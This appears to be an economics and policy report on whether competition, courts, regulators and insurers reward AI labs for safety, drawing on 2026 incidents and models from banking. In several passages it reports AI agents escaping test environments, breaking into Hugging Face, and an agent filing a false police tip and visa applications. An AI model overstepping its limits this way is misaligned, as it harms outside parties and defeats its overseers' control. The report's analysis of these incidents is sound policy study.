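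Most of the 9-point fall in OpenAI's share of spending came from a 42% drop in its average token price over those weeks, as businesses paid lower rates or chose cheaper models. Its share of tokens fell only from 40.2% to 37.2%, which would have lowered its share of spending by about 3 points at September's average prices. Total token use grew by 37%, so OpenAI's customers were using about a quarter more tokens than before the admission.

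Even the remaining 3 points may have had another cause. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI scrapped a release of its Astra model because of security problems, so customers had one fewer new product to try. For October as a whole, Kharazian found that token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, the reverse of the weekly pattern. The weekly data cover only businesses that use Ramp's token-tracking product, and a single week can easily be unusual.

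### Why so few businesses left

The launch of GPT-5.6 Sol is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's resilience. The Financial Times credited it with reviving OpenAI's revenue after a slow start to the year. Ramp found that Sol soon made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) notes that Sol was also one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. Many businesses therefore adopted a model involved in the breach. The incident may even have convinced some of them that Sol was powerful, though nobody seems to have tested that.

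Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, did not appeal much to dissatisfied customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts its price at roughly $10 per million tokens, twice that of Sol. A month after its release, Fable accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. Kitson adds that Anthropic was criticized for keeping Fable users' data for 30 days. Still, a business that wanted to leave OpenAI could have chosen a cheaper Anthropic model, so Fable's price can't have been a decisive obstacle.

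Price cuts are a weaker explanation for what happened in August. They may have persuaded some customers to stay with OpenAI, but Anthropic cut its prices too. The average price businesses paid for tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 per million in March to $0.68 in early September. The much steeper fall in OpenAI's prices in October could have helped it keep customers after the second disclosure.

Annual contracts probably delayed some departures. If renewals fall evenly over the year, only about 28% of customers with annual contracts had a chance to leave between 21 July and the end of October. But many of Ramp's businesses can evidently leave at any time, since each lab was losing about 4% of its business customers every month in early 2026.

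Customers who did want a safer supplier had no obvious alternative, unlike the consumers who objected to the Pentagon deal. Anthropic admitted to similar incidents little more than a week after OpenAI did.

The breach also did no known damage to most of OpenAI's business customers. The victims were outsiders, like the people in Grok's images, and OpenAI's products kept working. Customers would have had a stronger reason to cancel if an OpenAI agent had deleted their own files.

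Ramp's data can't show how much each of these explanations contributed, because they lack a comparison group. There was no full month in which customers knew about OpenAI's incident but not Anthropic's. The other labs are poor comparisons because Ramp's count misses most of Google's customers and new products were raising xAI's share.

A better test would compare individual businesses whose contracts with OpenAI came up for renewal shortly before 21 July with those whose contracts came up shortly after. The two groups would have faced nearly the same prices and products, so a lower renewal rate in the second group would suggest that the breach led some customers to leave.

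### Large companies and named customers

Ramp's sample may miss the customers with the most to lose from a rogue agent. When Anthropic took the lead in the spring, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that its big corporate deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", according to *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*. That objection is only partly right, because Ramp also counts invoices and bank transfers. But large corporations often use other companies' expense systems, in which case Ramp's data would include none of their payments.

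OpenAI does better in surveys of larger companies. Before the breach, the venture capital firm a16z found that OpenAI received about 56% of enterprises' spending on AI models, and that 44% of enterprises used Anthropic's models in their actual operations. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Without a repeat of these surveys after July, it is hard to know whether large companies reacted to the breach differently from Ramp's customers.

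No large company appears to have announced publicly that it was leaving OpenAI because of the breach, though companies have little reason to publicise a change of supplier. Alspach quotes Chris Cagnazzi, an executive at the IT services company Presidio, who called the incident "extremely scary", but his comment does not show that customers cancelled contracts.

Companies that described changes in their purchasing mostly cited cost. Before the breach, Uber limited its employees' use of AI after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). In September, Ramp said that businesses were making cheaper models the default for their staff. Such rules reduce spending on the most capable models from every lab, and a researcher looking only at revenue could mistake this effect for contagion from the breach.

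Some businesses may have responded by adding a second supplier, but many already had one. According to Ramp, 52% of the businesses that paid OpenAI or Anthropic in May paid both. Those businesses could move sensitive work from one to the other without changing either company's adoption share.

### Investors

Investors' reactions are even harder to measure, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the incidents became known. Researchers therefore can't run an event study like the one Naumovska and Lavie used for fraud at software companies. Private funding rounds set a price for each company only occasionally, and no published price seems to isolate the effect of the July or September disclosures.

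Shares in a listed partner offer an indirect measure of investors' reaction. SoftBank is a Japanese investment group that borrows heavily to fund OpenAI, and its shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, according to *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The timing doesn't fit OpenAI's disclosures well, since the fall came 19 days after its report on the breach and 11 days before its next admission. Other AI shares also fell that day, amid talk of a slowdown.

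Lenders seem to have been less worried. SoftBank had sought a $10 billion loan for its investment in OpenAI and secured $11.87 billion. This is weak evidence of confidence in OpenAI itself, since SoftBank must repay the loan whatever happens to OpenAI.

One of OpenAI's competitors, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has traded shares. Kharazian reports that investors "punished" the company after the Democrats' election victories in November because of Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration. Kharazian thought they had overreacted, since businesses showed no sign of buying less from it. Investors can thus lower a lab's share price because they expect trouble from the government, even while its sales are growing. A study of share prices after a safety incident would have to separate that fear from any expected loss of customers.

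Both labs plan to sell shares to the public, which gives them more reason to care about their business customers. In May, Axios described them as racing toward stock market listings that could be among the largest in history, with business adoption as a key measure for investors. A lab that lost customers to its rival shortly before listing might have to accept a lower price for its shares. That risk might lead a lab to take more care to prevent incidents, or to disclose them more slowly.

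### What companies tell investors about AI risks

Companies whose shares trade in the US must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies had warned in these filings of the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

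Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. AI models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder largely agreed with the results. For 1,901 incidents, the companies had filed reports both before and after the event.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
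|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings disclosed the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, which can hurt the company directly, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or to the supply of reliable news. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% of incidents led to a revised warning that mentioned the event.

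The 50% figure depends on how finely Allmendinger and colleagues divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, companies had failed to warn of 42% of the incidents. If a warning about any harm from AI counted, the share was still 26%. But almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so even the incidents that count as disclosed may have surprised investors.

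Investors may learn little from such a warning. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for example, listed "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as possible problems. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read.) Later that year, Meta admitted that its own models had caused an incident like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Investors could not have judged from the warning how likely such an incident was, or whether Meta was more careful than its competitors.

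Listed companies may still benefit from warnings of this kind. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, which found that share prices react less to an incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. That gives a lab a reason to disclose every conceivable danger. Similarly, after the regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of attacks regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

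If AI labs follow the same pattern after going public, investors will have trouble telling a careful lab from a careless one. Contagion could then be stronger, as it was for little-known rivals of the companies in the accounting frauds.

The definition of materiality may also help explain why so many incidents go unmentioned. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July, it could have cited its steady sales as evidence that the breach mattered little to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that public authorities could change this by holding companies accountable for harm to outsiders, which would make that harm a financial risk.

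## Regulators, courts and insurers

Businesses kept buying from OpenAI after its models broke into another company, so its customers gave it little reason to be more careful. Governments, courts and insurers can make such harm expensive. The effect on competitors depends on which companies bear the cost. If a regulator suspends only the company at fault, competitors can take its customers. If the regulator imposes new duties on every company, competitors bear costs from an incident they didn't cause, so each has a stake in how the others behave.

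### Cruise and Waymo

The clearest example of a penalty on one company comes from driverless taxis. In the summer of 2023, San Francisco had two such services: Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both to charge for driverless rides at any hour.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, and a year later it admitted to filing a false report about the accident.

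General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition. Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, had kept driving during the suspension, so the suspension harmed Cruise well beyond the lost fares.

California's figures show how fast Waymo grew:

| Month | Waymo's driverless rides in California |
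|---|---|
| August 2023 (paid rides) | about 12,600 |
| August 2024 (paid rides) | about 312,000 |
| September 2025 | about 1.02 million |
| September 2026 | 1.53 million |

The first figure is low partly because Waymo had only just gained permission to charge fares. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the last figure and reports that it was 50% higher than a year earlier.

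Waymo's market share also rose from almost nothing. The data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo had 22% of the ride-hailing market within its San Francisco service area by November 2024. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) cites YipitData's estimate that in 2026 robotaxis accounted for 15% of order value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. The lower San Francisco figure probably covers a wider area, so it isn't evidence of a decline.

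Little of this growth could have come from Cruise's passengers. Cruise had about 400 driverless cars across all its cities. Even at 20 rides per car per day, these would have provided 56,000 rides a week, less than a sixth of the 357,000 that Waymo was providing in California by September 2026. Most of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have used Uber or Lyft, driven themselves or stayed at home. The suspension helped Waymo mainly by removing its closest rival while the market was still small.

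Contagion did Waymo little harm. In February 2024 the Public Utilities Commission put Waymo's application to expand into Los Angeles on hold for further review, but approved it on 1 March.

Waymo responded to its rival's collapse mostly by expanding. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tesla entered the market in Austin in June 2025, though with an employee in each car to supervise.

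It's less clear whether Waymo also became more careful. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 10 in the previous quarter and the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable data. But those records start too late to compare with 2023, and they count any contact, however minor. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its rides fell, but nothing links that decision to Cruise's accident.

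Cruise was punished partly for misleading regulators, so a competitor could avoid the same punishment by being candid, without slowing its expansion. Unlike driverless taxi services, most AI labs don't need a permit to operate. The nearest equivalent to Cruise's suspension was the US government's two-week suspension of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026. Anthropic's adoption share still rose that month, but a short ban on one of several models is a far milder penalty than Cruise's.

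### Lawsuits over harm to young users

Lawsuits over chatbots' harm to young people began with a small company and spread to the largest ones. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Other families also sued. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company then added messages directing users to mental health resources and blocked users under 18 from open-ended chats. It agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases and filed for bankruptcy that October.

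Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from his court declaration, as reported by the technology site 404 Media. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, so the company would have been losing money even without the lawsuits.

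Larger companies can survive such losses because they can raise new money or subsidise AI from advertising. A legal bill that OpenAI or Google could easily pay might close a small competitor. Liability could therefore move customers towards the biggest companies whether or not they are safer.

But Character.AI's users may not have to move. In December a company newly created by an investment firm won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for other assets. Together, the two bids equal about 5% of Character.AI's 2023 valuation of $1 billion.

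Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale because the data included children's intimate conversations. They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the first such lawsuit against the company. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states accused OpenAI of building users' trust and then abusing it by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (*OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, Scripps News,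 2026).

The states' lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to a large payout. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. The headline of Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that the states also brought up OpenAI's hacking agents. One incident can therefore add to the legal cost of another, even if customers ignored both.

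A lawsuit against one company can also raise the legal risk for its competitors. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case allowed her to pursue product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's app. Lawyers could then use the same argument against other chatbot companies.

OpenAI responded to the states by calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Such policies would suit OpenAI, because a company that restricts its teenage users may lose them to a competitor that doesn't, and a rule for everyone removes that disadvantage.

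### Which companies acted before a lawsuit

If only defendants had added safeguards for young people, fear of liability would be the likely reason. But at least two companies acted without any known lawsuit over a chatbot's role in a young person's death:

| Date | Company | Safeguard | Earlier lawsuit of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Announced parental controls | Yes |
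| September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduced parental controls | Yes |
| October 2025 | Meta | Announced parental controls for chats with AI characters | None known |
| October 2025 | Character.AI | Announced a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Yes |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Said it was developing software to detect underage users | None known |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Introduced ChatGPT for Teens | Yes |

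Meta's announcement looks partly like an attempt to repair its reputation. Two months earlier, Reuters had revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta also had legal reasons to act. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six other companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected young users.

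Anthropic is a better test because it was not among those seven companies and already required users to be adults. But it was one of about a dozen companies that received a warning letter from 44 state attorneys general in August, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Companies that had not been sued could reasonably expect to be, so the dates alone don't show whether they acted to avoid liability or to protect their reputations.

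The effect of lawsuits is easier to isolate in medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading American manufacturers between 1995 and 2020. When patients sued over a type of device, the defendants became about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product of that type while the case lasted, about seven years on average. Competitors selling the same type of device also introduced fewer new products, though the drop was smaller.

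Lawsuits might be more common for types of device that companies were already abandoning. To rule this out, Galasso and Luo used changes in the law and in public information that made lawsuits more or less likely for other reasons. In 2008, for example, the US Supreme Court shielded devices that had passed the strictest federal review from many state-law claims. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and the change confirmed the link between lawsuits and fewer new products.

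The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were also safer. If AI companies behave similarly, a lawsuit over a companion chatbot would make competitors more cautious about companion chatbots but have little effect on their coding tools. But a seven-year delay could matter more in AI, because ChatGPT has not existed that long.

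Researchers could make a similar comparison between jurisdictions. If AI companies mainly fear lawsuits, they will probably introduce safeguards first where families can sue most easily. If they mainly fear for their reputations, they will probably introduce safeguards everywhere at about the same time.

### The European inquiries

The European Union's response to the summer's hacking incidents has burdened both the companies responsible and their competitors. The Commission, the EU's executive body, was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July 2026, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

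*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia in August. Most had no known part in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The Commission might have sent those requests anyway, because lawmakers had set the enforcement date long before the incidents. But the incidents seem to have had some influence, since the Commission asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). It also asked about copyright, which had nothing to do with the hacks (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026).

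A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of its model. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can test the model itself and demand access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

By October the focus had narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing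 the companies' replies.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's sales in the previous financial year. Three percent of annualised revenue in summer 2026 would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic, but the real limits would probably be lower because both companies have grown fast. If both paid, neither would gain much advantage over the other, but a lab outside the investigation, such as Google DeepMind, could benefit.

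The Commission may not have the authority to punish these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers have questioned that interpretation. If the lawyers are right, a lab would have to control the risks of the models it sells but could face no European penalty for an accident in its own tests, where the worst known escapes began.

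One lab's incident has also led the US government to impose obligations on its competitors. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered all frontier AI companies to disclose any similar incidents and help the organisations affected, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). Such an order reduces the advantage of not disclosing incidents, if the government can detect violations.

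### Strict liability

Kahn reports growing support for strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care and did not intend the harm. The law in many places already applies this rule to owners of dangerous animals, so someone whose tiger injures a neighbour is liable however strong the cage was.

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts often judge this partly by what other companies do. A lab that matches its competitors' precautions may therefore escape liability, which gives it little reason to do more.

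Suppose a lab could cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1% by spending $2 million on stronger containment. The expected harm would fall by $5 million, so a lab that must pay for any accident would save $3 million on average. A lab facing only a negligence claim would save nothing in damages if competitors don't use the stronger containment and the court accepts their practice as reasonable.

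Strict liability works less well if the lab is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages. A lab with $100 million could lose only that much in the accident, so the stronger containment would save it an average of $1 million but cost $2 million. Character.AI had between $50 million and $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy, and even the richest lab might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

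Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies to compete with their customers. A lab that had to pay for harm other companies caused with its model might prefer to build the applications itself and control how people use them. That would hurt the smaller companies that now buy access to the model.

Makers of open-weight models would find it even harder to protect themselves from liability. The maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a dangerous customer and charge enough to cover the risk. Once anyone can download a model, its maker can do none of these things and may earn nothing from its users. Some makers would probably stop publishing their models. A liability law in one country might also drive out domestic makers while foreign ones stayed outside its courts' jurisdiction.

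Galasso and Luo describe a precedent in medical devices. After a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants, and innovation in those implants fell sharply. The same could happen in AI. According to Bot Mutiny, Character.AI had been saving money by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. If strict liability covered the original developers of such models, families who couldn't collect from a bankrupt app company would have a reason to sue those developers.

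Some people would welcome fewer open models. OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned that powerful open models will bring a wave of cybersecurity problems. He may be right, but OpenAI also competes with those models.

### Insurance

Insurance could help when a company can't pay for the harm it causes, because the insurer pays the victims. But it could also make accidents more likely, because a lab that no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

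Insurers can inspect a lab, require certain precautions, refuse to cover it, or make it pay the first part of any claim. They can also charge each lab according to its own risk. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Lab X causes an average of $10 million a year in insured harm, and Lab Y causes $30 million. X can halve its harm by spending $4 million a year on better testing. For simplicity, premiums equal expected claims.

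| | X's premium before | X's premium after | X's net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab pays for its own risk | $10 million | $5 million | +$1 million |
| Both labs pay the same | $20 million | $17.5 million | −$1.5 million |

X profits from caution if insurers price the two companies separately, but if both pay the same premium, X loses money on the same precaution and Y saves $2.5 million without doing anything. A serious accident at Y would then also raise X's premium, even though X has no way to change Y's conduct. Uniform pricing therefore spreads the cost of an incident across the industry, just as a new regulation would.

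If the labs jointly owned an insurer, called a mutual, they would share one another's losses and so have a reason to demand inspections and charge careless members higher premiums. Trout considers a mutual the best way to cover catastrophes caused by the few largest AI developers, but thinks one is unlikely to form unless the law makes such insurance compulsory. He would also bar a lab from meeting that requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the lab would then be judging its own risk.

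Trout expects insurance to do the most good where accidents harm people other than a company's customers. Customers who get hurt can take their business elsewhere, which already gives the company some reason to be careful, but outsiders such as Hugging Face cannot. Insurance might therefore encourage caution where competition for customers does not.

Critics of this idea point out that insurers have often failed to make their customers safer. Some have set premiums too low to win market share. Others have encouraged companies to complete safety checklists or hide information instead of reducing risk. Trout proposes solving the first problem with a single specialised insurer. It would have no rivals to undercut, but the lack of competition could also let it overcharge.

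Catastrophes are also too rare for an insurer to judge a lab by its past claims. A lab that has had no disaster in five years may be careful or just lucky. The insurer would have to rely on inspections and on smaller incidents, such as a model escaping a test without doing harm. If reporting such incidents raised a lab's premium, the lab would have a reason to stop looking for them. Under that pricing, Anthropic's search through its old test runs might have raised its premium.

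Compulsory insurance could burden open models too, because a developer that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay the premium. Trout's proposal would avoid some of this burden by covering only a few major developers. Smaller developers could then keep releasing open models, but people harmed by those models might have no one to compensate them.

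## When a competitor's failure makes caution pay

Liability and insurance make a lab pay for its own accidents. A lab that has avoided accidents can also gain when a competitor has one, by winning the customers who leave. Economists made this argument about banks before anyone applied it to AI.

### The last bank standing

A bank can raise its profits for a while by making speculative loans, which pay well unless the borrowers default. The main restraint is the bank's charter value, which is the value of the expected future profits it would lose if it failed.

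*Last Bank Standing* (Perotti and Suarez, 2001) points out that these future profits depend partly on whether competitors survive. If the authorities let a solvent bank take over a failed one, the survivor faces less competition and earns more. A bank therefore has more to lose by failing when its competitors are likely to fail.

Suppose a speculative loan would earn a bank an extra $1.5 million but raise its chance of failure by ten percentage points. If the bank's future profits are worth $10 million, the added risk costs $1 million on average, so the loan is worth making. But if the bank expects to inherit a reckless competitor's business, its future profits might be worth $20 million. The same risk would then cost $2 million on average, and the bank should refuse the loan.

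Economists call two banks' risk choices strategic substitutes if each bank gains less from taking risks when the other takes more, and strategic complements if it gains more.

A temporary increase in concentration after a bank fails discourages speculative lending much more effectively than having few banks from the start, because only a bank that is still solvent can benefit. Regulators can later admit new banks to limit the harm from weaker competition. Perotti and Suarez found that having few banks from the start does not reduce speculative lending and may increase it.

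Banking history gives some reason to doubt that prudent banks gain market share when others fail. *Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023) uses the balance sheets of more than 11,000 banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. A country's five largest banks typically gained market share in crises, because small banks failed more often or merged into larger ones. Yet the largest banks had tended to take more risk beforehand and suffered greater equity losses. If size protects AI labs in the same way, the biggest lab could gain a failed competitor's customers without having been careful.

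### A tournament between banks

The last-survivor argument also assumes that the government will let a bank fail. When a crisis threatens several large banks at once, the government usually rescues them to protect the economy. *Let the Worst One Fail* (Philippon and Wang, 2021) shows that if each bank's rescue money can depend only on its own results, no credible policy will stop every bank from taking the maximum risk.

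The proposed solution is a tournament. The government accepts that it will have to spend a certain total, but gives more to the banks that performed best. If it has $10 billion for two banks, it could pay the better one $8 billion and the worse one $2 billion, instead of $5 billion each. The banks still know that a rescue will come, but each would get $6 billion more by being the safer of the two.

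The tournament works best when healthy banks can easily take over the customers of weak ones. If a bank's services are hard to replace, the government has to help it even if it performed badly. Financial links between banks can cause a worse problem. If money given to one bank also supports others, the cheapest policy is to rescue the most connected bank, which then has no reason to be careful.

A government that buys from several AI labs could use the same approach. After a series of incidents, it might not be able to drop every lab, but it could move contracts to the one with the best safety record. That threat would be weak against a lab whose models the government could not replace.

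### Shared reputation and shared blame

A careful company wins a failed competitor's customers only if those customers can tell it is careful. Trout argues that customers often know an industry's reputation better than the quality of a particular product. Businesses find AI models especially hard to judge because the models are complex, change quickly and come with little information about their training data.

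Companies that share a reputation can free-ride on each other's care. Suppose four labs benefit equally from public trust in AI, and one of them could prevent $20 million of damage to that trust by spending $10 million on safety. The industry would gain a net $10 million, but the lab that paid would get only $5 million of the benefit, so it would lose $5 million.

The economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), which Trout cites, models how outsiders judge people partly by their group's past because they see each individual's record only imperfectly. Good behaviour therefore brings little benefit in a group with a bad name, which can keep the group's reputation bad long after the original offenders have left. A new AI lab could likewise find that caution gains it little because older labs have already lost the public's trust.

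Free-riding should be less of a problem for faults that customers notice. Trout expects competition to encourage labs to fix frequent errors, such as invented facts, because a more reliable model sells better. That incentive is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lab can neglect the risk for years without its customers noticing.

Companies may also escape some blame when their competitors fail too. Customers who want to leave have nowhere better to go, and each company can describe its incident as an industry-wide problem. Nobody seems to have measured how much an AI lab benefits from sharing blame this way. Bank rescues are the nearest parallel, since a government that would let one bank fail may feel obliged to save several that fail at once.

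### What avoiding an incident is worth

A small model, original to this report, combines these forces. If a lab has an incident and its rival doesn't, the lab loses *L*. If both have one, each loses *m × L*, where *m* is below 1 because they share the blame. If only the rival has one, the lab gains *G*, the value of the customers it wins through diversion minus its losses from contagion. The rival has an incident with probability *q*, whatever the lab does.

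An incident therefore costs the lab *(1 − q)L + qmL* on average, while staying clean earns it *qG*. Adding the two gives the value of avoiding an incident:

*L − q[(1 − m)L − G]*

The term *(1 − m)L* is the part of the loss that a lab escapes by failing at the same time as its rival. A riskier rival strengthens the case for caution only if *G* is larger than that. With *L* = 10 and *m* = 0.4, the lab escapes 6, so *G* has to exceed 6:

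| Gain from a rival's incident (*G*) | Safe rival (*q* = 0) | Risky rival (*q* = 0.5) | Very risky rival (*q* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (contagion outweighs diversion) | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 11 | 11.6 |

Even a lab that gains from its rival's incident can thus have less reason to be careful when the rival is risky. With *G* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, the chance of winning customers adds 1 to the value of caution, but the chance of sharing the blame subtracts 3.

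Contagion further weakens a lab's incentive to be careful, because the lab has less to lose if a rival is going to ruin the industry's reputation anyway. Contagion also gives the lab a stake in its rival's safety, but the lab can't protect that stake by being careful itself. It would do better to make the rival safer, for example by sharing safety research or supporting regulation.

The size of *G* also determines whether caution spreads from one lab to the other. Suppose that careful testing cuts a lab's chance of an incident from 50% to 10% and costs 3.5. With *G* = 2, the testing is worth 3.84 if the rival also tests carefully, but only 3.2 if it doesn't. Testing is therefore worth its cost only when the rival tests carefully too, so if both labs were careful, or both careless, neither would gain by changing alone.

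With *G* = 8, testing is worth 4.08 to a lab if its rival is careful and 4.4 if its rival is careless, so both labs would pay 3.5 for it. If testing cost 4.2, only one of them would pay. The prospect of winning a rival's customers is a weaker incentive when the rival is already careful, so it can leave a market with one careful lab and one careless one.

Recent cases suggest very different values for *L* and *G*. Cruise lost its whole business after its accident and Waymo was left with little competition, so both were large. OpenAI's share of business customers rose slightly after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic gained on it more slowly than before. *L* and *G* therefore both seem to have been close to zero among business customers, which leaves little reward for caution whatever the rival does.

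The assumption that *m* is below 1 may also be wrong. Legislators might restrict the whole industry after two serious accidents but not after one, and each lab could then lose more than if it had failed alone. In that case, a risky rival would make caution more valuable even if *G* were zero.

Customers can reward safety even when no rival has failed. Businesses that build products on a lab's model bear some of the cost when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among these businesses generally leads the lab to invest more in safety. But the paper's main economic model includes only one lab, so the finding may not apply to a lab that could lose customers to a faster rival.

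### When caution means delay

A careful lab can't win a failed rival's customers without a product they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose, in the example with *G* = 8, that delay leaves the careful lab with a competitive product only half the time. Its expected gain falls to 4, and avoiding an incident is worth 9 instead of 11, before counting sales lost during the delay. The rival's riskiness would strengthen the lab's caution only if the lab had a competitive product more than three-quarters of the time.

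*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. Releasing an unsafe system causes an incident, and the company pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. If both companies release immediately and only one system is safe, its maker gets the whole market in the next period, like a bank whose competitors have all failed.

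Waiting can also be profitable, because a company that waits can enter without competition if the first company's system fails. But if the system is safe, the first company keeps more than half of the market, because its early users supply data for improvements and find it costly to switch. A company that expects its rival's system to be safe therefore has more reason to hurry.

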